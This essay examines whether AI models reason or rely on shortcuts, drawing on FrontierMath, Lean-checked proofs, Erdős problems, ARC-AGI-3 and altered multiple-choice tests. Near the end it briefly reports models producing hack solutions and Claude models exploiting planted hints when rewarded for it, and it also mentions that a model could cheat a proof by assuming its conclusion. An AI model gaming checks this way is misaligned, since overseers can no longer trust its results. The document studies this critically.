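Fodor expected no better from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Fodor argued that they generate many candidate lines of reasoning and use learned heuristics to choose among them, so they imitate steps from their training data without learning how the problem works. In this view, training them on their own solutions would not help, because nobody could easily check that the steps led to the answer.

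Fodor was also unpersuaded by FrontierMath, then a new benchmark of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Its creators wrote that the problems demanded "deep theoretical understanding, creative insight, and specialized expertise". Fodor replied that this might be true for people but not for models. The answers were numerical and nobody marked the reasoning, so a model might guess correctly. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and held some of the solutions.

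### Were the FrontierMath answers guesses?

Guessing the answer to a hard math problem usually means working out a few small cases, spotting a pattern and assuming that it continues. For example, if someone marks one to five points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, the lines cut the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. A person who assumed that the number keeps doubling would get full marks on a question about five points, but would answer 32 for six points, when the correct answer is 31.

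Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, looked for such guesses by asking 14 mathematicians to read 29 attempts by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Thirteen attempts reached the right answer. In a substantial minority of those, the model had skipped some of the intended reasoning. In one case, it got the answer by using a correct conjecture that it did not try to prove. Usually, though, the mathematicians found no guessing. Fodor's suspicion was partly right about this model, as far as its written reasoning can be trusted.

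The scores were also misleading about how well models could write proofs. Because o3 got 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch's lead mathematician had expected it to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must prove their answers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that o3-mini-high got 32% with a programming tool and was still far below the gold-medal standard.

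Epoch added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, although Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave a slightly higher figure for o4-mini. Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
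| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | Corrected |

Some of the later rise may come from corrections to the benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026. When a problem's answer key is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit.

Leaked solutions probably don't explain the progress up to GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this model solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI and 25% of those OpenAI could see. The difference is not statistically significant, but leaked solutions should have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see. On one problem, the model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended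 work. This bypassed what the author wanted to test, but the model was using a published theorem rather than an unreliable rule.

Tier 4 still gives credit for the answer alone, so even a score of 97.6% does not exclude guessing on some problems. There is better evidence about the last problem to be solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote it, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was fairly close to his own, according to henry's 2026 article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. This is only one problem, chosen because no earlier model had solved it.

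### What a proof checker excludes

A model has much less room to guess when it must write a complete proof. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs, and a computer checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Lean would reject the claim that the number of regions in a circle always doubles, because no valid proof of it exists. It would also reject a true conjecture that came without a proof.

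On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

- **The statement is right.** Experts had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library.
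- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- **The proof is of that statement.** Two independent programs compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the library's version.
- **Every step is valid.** Several checkers accepted the proof, including some written independently in other programming languages.

The first and third checks matter because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. If someone formalised a conjecture about positive whole numbers and forgot to exclude zero, a model might "refute" it with zero. A model could also cheat by assuming the conclusion somewhere in the code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) ruled this out by confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

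This answers Fodor's objection that nobody could easily check a model's steps. Claude also could not have memorized a solution, since there was none to memorize. But Alpöge and Claude worked together, so the proof does not measure what a model can do alone.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which models worked without human help to prove or disprove 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 each. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) settled none. In further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five.

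The comparison with the Erdős problems doesn't show that Sol and Fable 5 guessed their answers on Tier 4, where they scored 83% and 90%. The Erdős problems are much harder, and writing a proof in Lean is a large task in itself. One 18-page proof that OpenAI's model wrote for a different Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

### Heuristics in the search for a proof

A checker examines the finished proof, not how the model found it. Suppose a model proposes complete proofs and only 1% of them are valid. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 is valid is

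1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The model is nearly always wrong, but the model and checker together will usually find a proof and will never accept a false one. Astra's extra attempts on the Erdős problems had similarly mixed results. It settled one problem in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each.

Fodor criticised RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, because models could submit many slightly different programs and keep the one that scored best. That program may score well only because it happens to suit the test. Repeated attempts are harmless when a proof checker does the scoring, because an invalid proof fails however many times the model tries.

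Trial and error alone would find few long proofs. If a proof needs 20 steps and there are ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so the heuristics that guide the search have to be very good. Human mathematicians also follow hunches that they prove later.

Counterexamples are easier to find by trial and error than general proofs, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. OpenAI gave a model 4,000 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the results on 372 of them. Only 21% were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs or disproofs.

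A model might also produce a valid proof by copying a published one. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case where copying was not enough. The theorem, about graded algebras, was first proved by Agata Smoktunowicz in 2006. The published proof relied on three theorems that were not available in Lean, and GPT-6.2 Astra found a way around them. The model may have used familiar techniques to do this, but it did more than transcribe a known solution.

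Fodor could still reply that proofs are weak evidence of general ability. *Line Goes Up?* lists automated theorem proving and chess among the things that programs without general intelligence have done. Evidence of broader ability has to come from other kinds of tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. Players get no rules and no stated goal, so they have to explore to learn what their actions do and how to win. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading laboratories' models at first scored under 1%, including GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%).

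Scores since then have depended heavily on the software around the model. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. An adapted setup, which uses the model provider's tools, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
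| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The setup can't fully explain Astra's score, though Constantin (2026) credits it in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The user intenex quotes a scorecard on which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8%, with an estimate of about 30% if it had used the adapted setup. The setup seems to have helped both models greatly, but most of the difference between 30% and 99.9% must come from the models.

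ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that reducing Astra's reasoning from the maximum to a medium level lowered its score on the standard setup from 62.7% to 38.6%, but its score on the adapted setup stayed above 98%. Perhaps the model needed the extra reasoning mainly to reconstruct what it had lost between moves. If so, many of its failures on the standard setup came from missing information, not from a shortcut that stopped working. Someone whose own software discards the model's reasoning should still expect results closer to those on the standard setup.

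A model can't easily succeed at an unfamiliar game with a memorized answer or a cue from an older test. But it could still use heuristics for this kind of game, learned from similar games in training. Fodor had noted that OpenAI trained o3 on the public puzzles of an earlier ARC benchmark before reporting its score.

How Astra played is more informative than its score. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be very unlikely if it had been trying moves blindly. ARC Prize also found that it wrote the mechanics of each game as compact logical rules and used them to plan. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is.

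### When the familiar answer is missing

The evidence that shortcuts persist comes mostly from slightly older models. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions after replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". For example, a question might ask for the capital of Australia and offer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra. If Canberra is replaced, a model that knows the answer can still reject the other three cities. A model that picks the city it most strongly associates with Australia will probably choose Sydney.

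Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model. Several large, widely used models did worse than chance, so they must have favored particular wrong options or avoided the new one. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made little difference, so a general sensitivity to changes doesn't explain the drop.

The new option might also be difficult because "None of the other answers" is often a filler in real exams, and a model might have learned to avoid it. That would be a different heuristic from recognising familiar answers. The altered questions also need a control in which this option is wrong, because a model that always chose it would score 100%.

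Larger models were not reliably more robust, but models trained specifically to reason lost much less accuracy than the others. The comparison used finished commercial and open models, which differ in many ways besides size and reasoning training, so it doesn't prove that the training caused the smaller loss. The reasoning result does fit the experiment in which written reasoning made GPT-4.1's answers more stable, and the size result fits the fake-news study in which the more powerful detector relied more narrowly on its training data.

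Reasoning lets a model check each option before choosing one. But training a model to reason can reinforce a shortcut if the shortcut earns the reward. Claude models used planted hints more often when Anthropic's researchers rewarded them for doing so. The effect of reasoning training on shortcuts therefore depends on whether a shortcut can solve the training problems.

The 16 models were all available by January 2026. Later models still had the problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 over-applied constraints on CORE-100, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced solutions that were hacks by experts' criteria. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and settled none of the Erdős problems. The strongest evidence of ability comes from newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so these studies can't establish how often those models take shortcuts.

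### How hard successes and easy failures can coexist

A model that can solve a very hard problem may still fail an easy one, because the difficulty of the intended rule is separate from how strongly a misleading cue affects the answer. The car-wash question requires almost no reasoning, but the short distance is a powerful misleading cue. An open problem in mathematics may require a great deal of reasoning and contain no familiar cue.

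A model can score lower on an easy problem than on a hard one, even if it is far better at the reasoning the easy one requires. The earlier formula for a model that sometimes follows a cue, accuracy = wr + (1 − w)c, shows how. Suppose a model follows the cue on 80% of errands like the car wash (w = 0.8), where the cue is always wrong (r = 0), and gets 99% of the rest right (c = 0.99). Its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.99, or about 20%. On a hard problem with no cue (w = 0), if the model applies the intended rule correctly 30% of the time (c = 0.3), its accuracy is 30%.

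Repeated attempts would widen the gap. On the hard problem, a checker can pick out one valid proof among many failures, but there is no similar checker for errands like the car-wash question. If the model answered that question 11 times independently and the user took the most common answer, it would be right only about 1% of the time. This may be partly why Marcus expects models to perform best in areas where a computer can verify the result.

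### Which claims the results rule out

Arguments about whether models "reason" or "match patterns" often run together claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence against it | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Models can only recall known answers | Proofs and disproofs of open Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra |
| Models can't produce long arguments without errors | Lean-checked proofs | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
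| Models can't work out unfamiliar rules | ARC-AGI-3 games | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| A high score means that a model can reject the wrong options | Multiple-choice tests without the familiar answer | 16 models available by January 2026 |
| A model that can apply a rule will do so whenever it matters | Paired errands in CORE-100 | Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |

Apple's puzzle study, with its models from early 2025, is no evidence for the first three claims about the models of late 2026.

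None of these results refutes Fodor's broadest claim, that models combine learned steps using complex heuristics. A good enough set of heuristics could find every one of the proofs and win every game. But the claim mattered because Fodor also predicted that such heuristics would not carry over reliably to most new problems. In mathematics, they have carried over to problems that nobody had solved. Lean proofs and ARC-AGI-3 don't test whether they carry over equally well to work that no computer can check.
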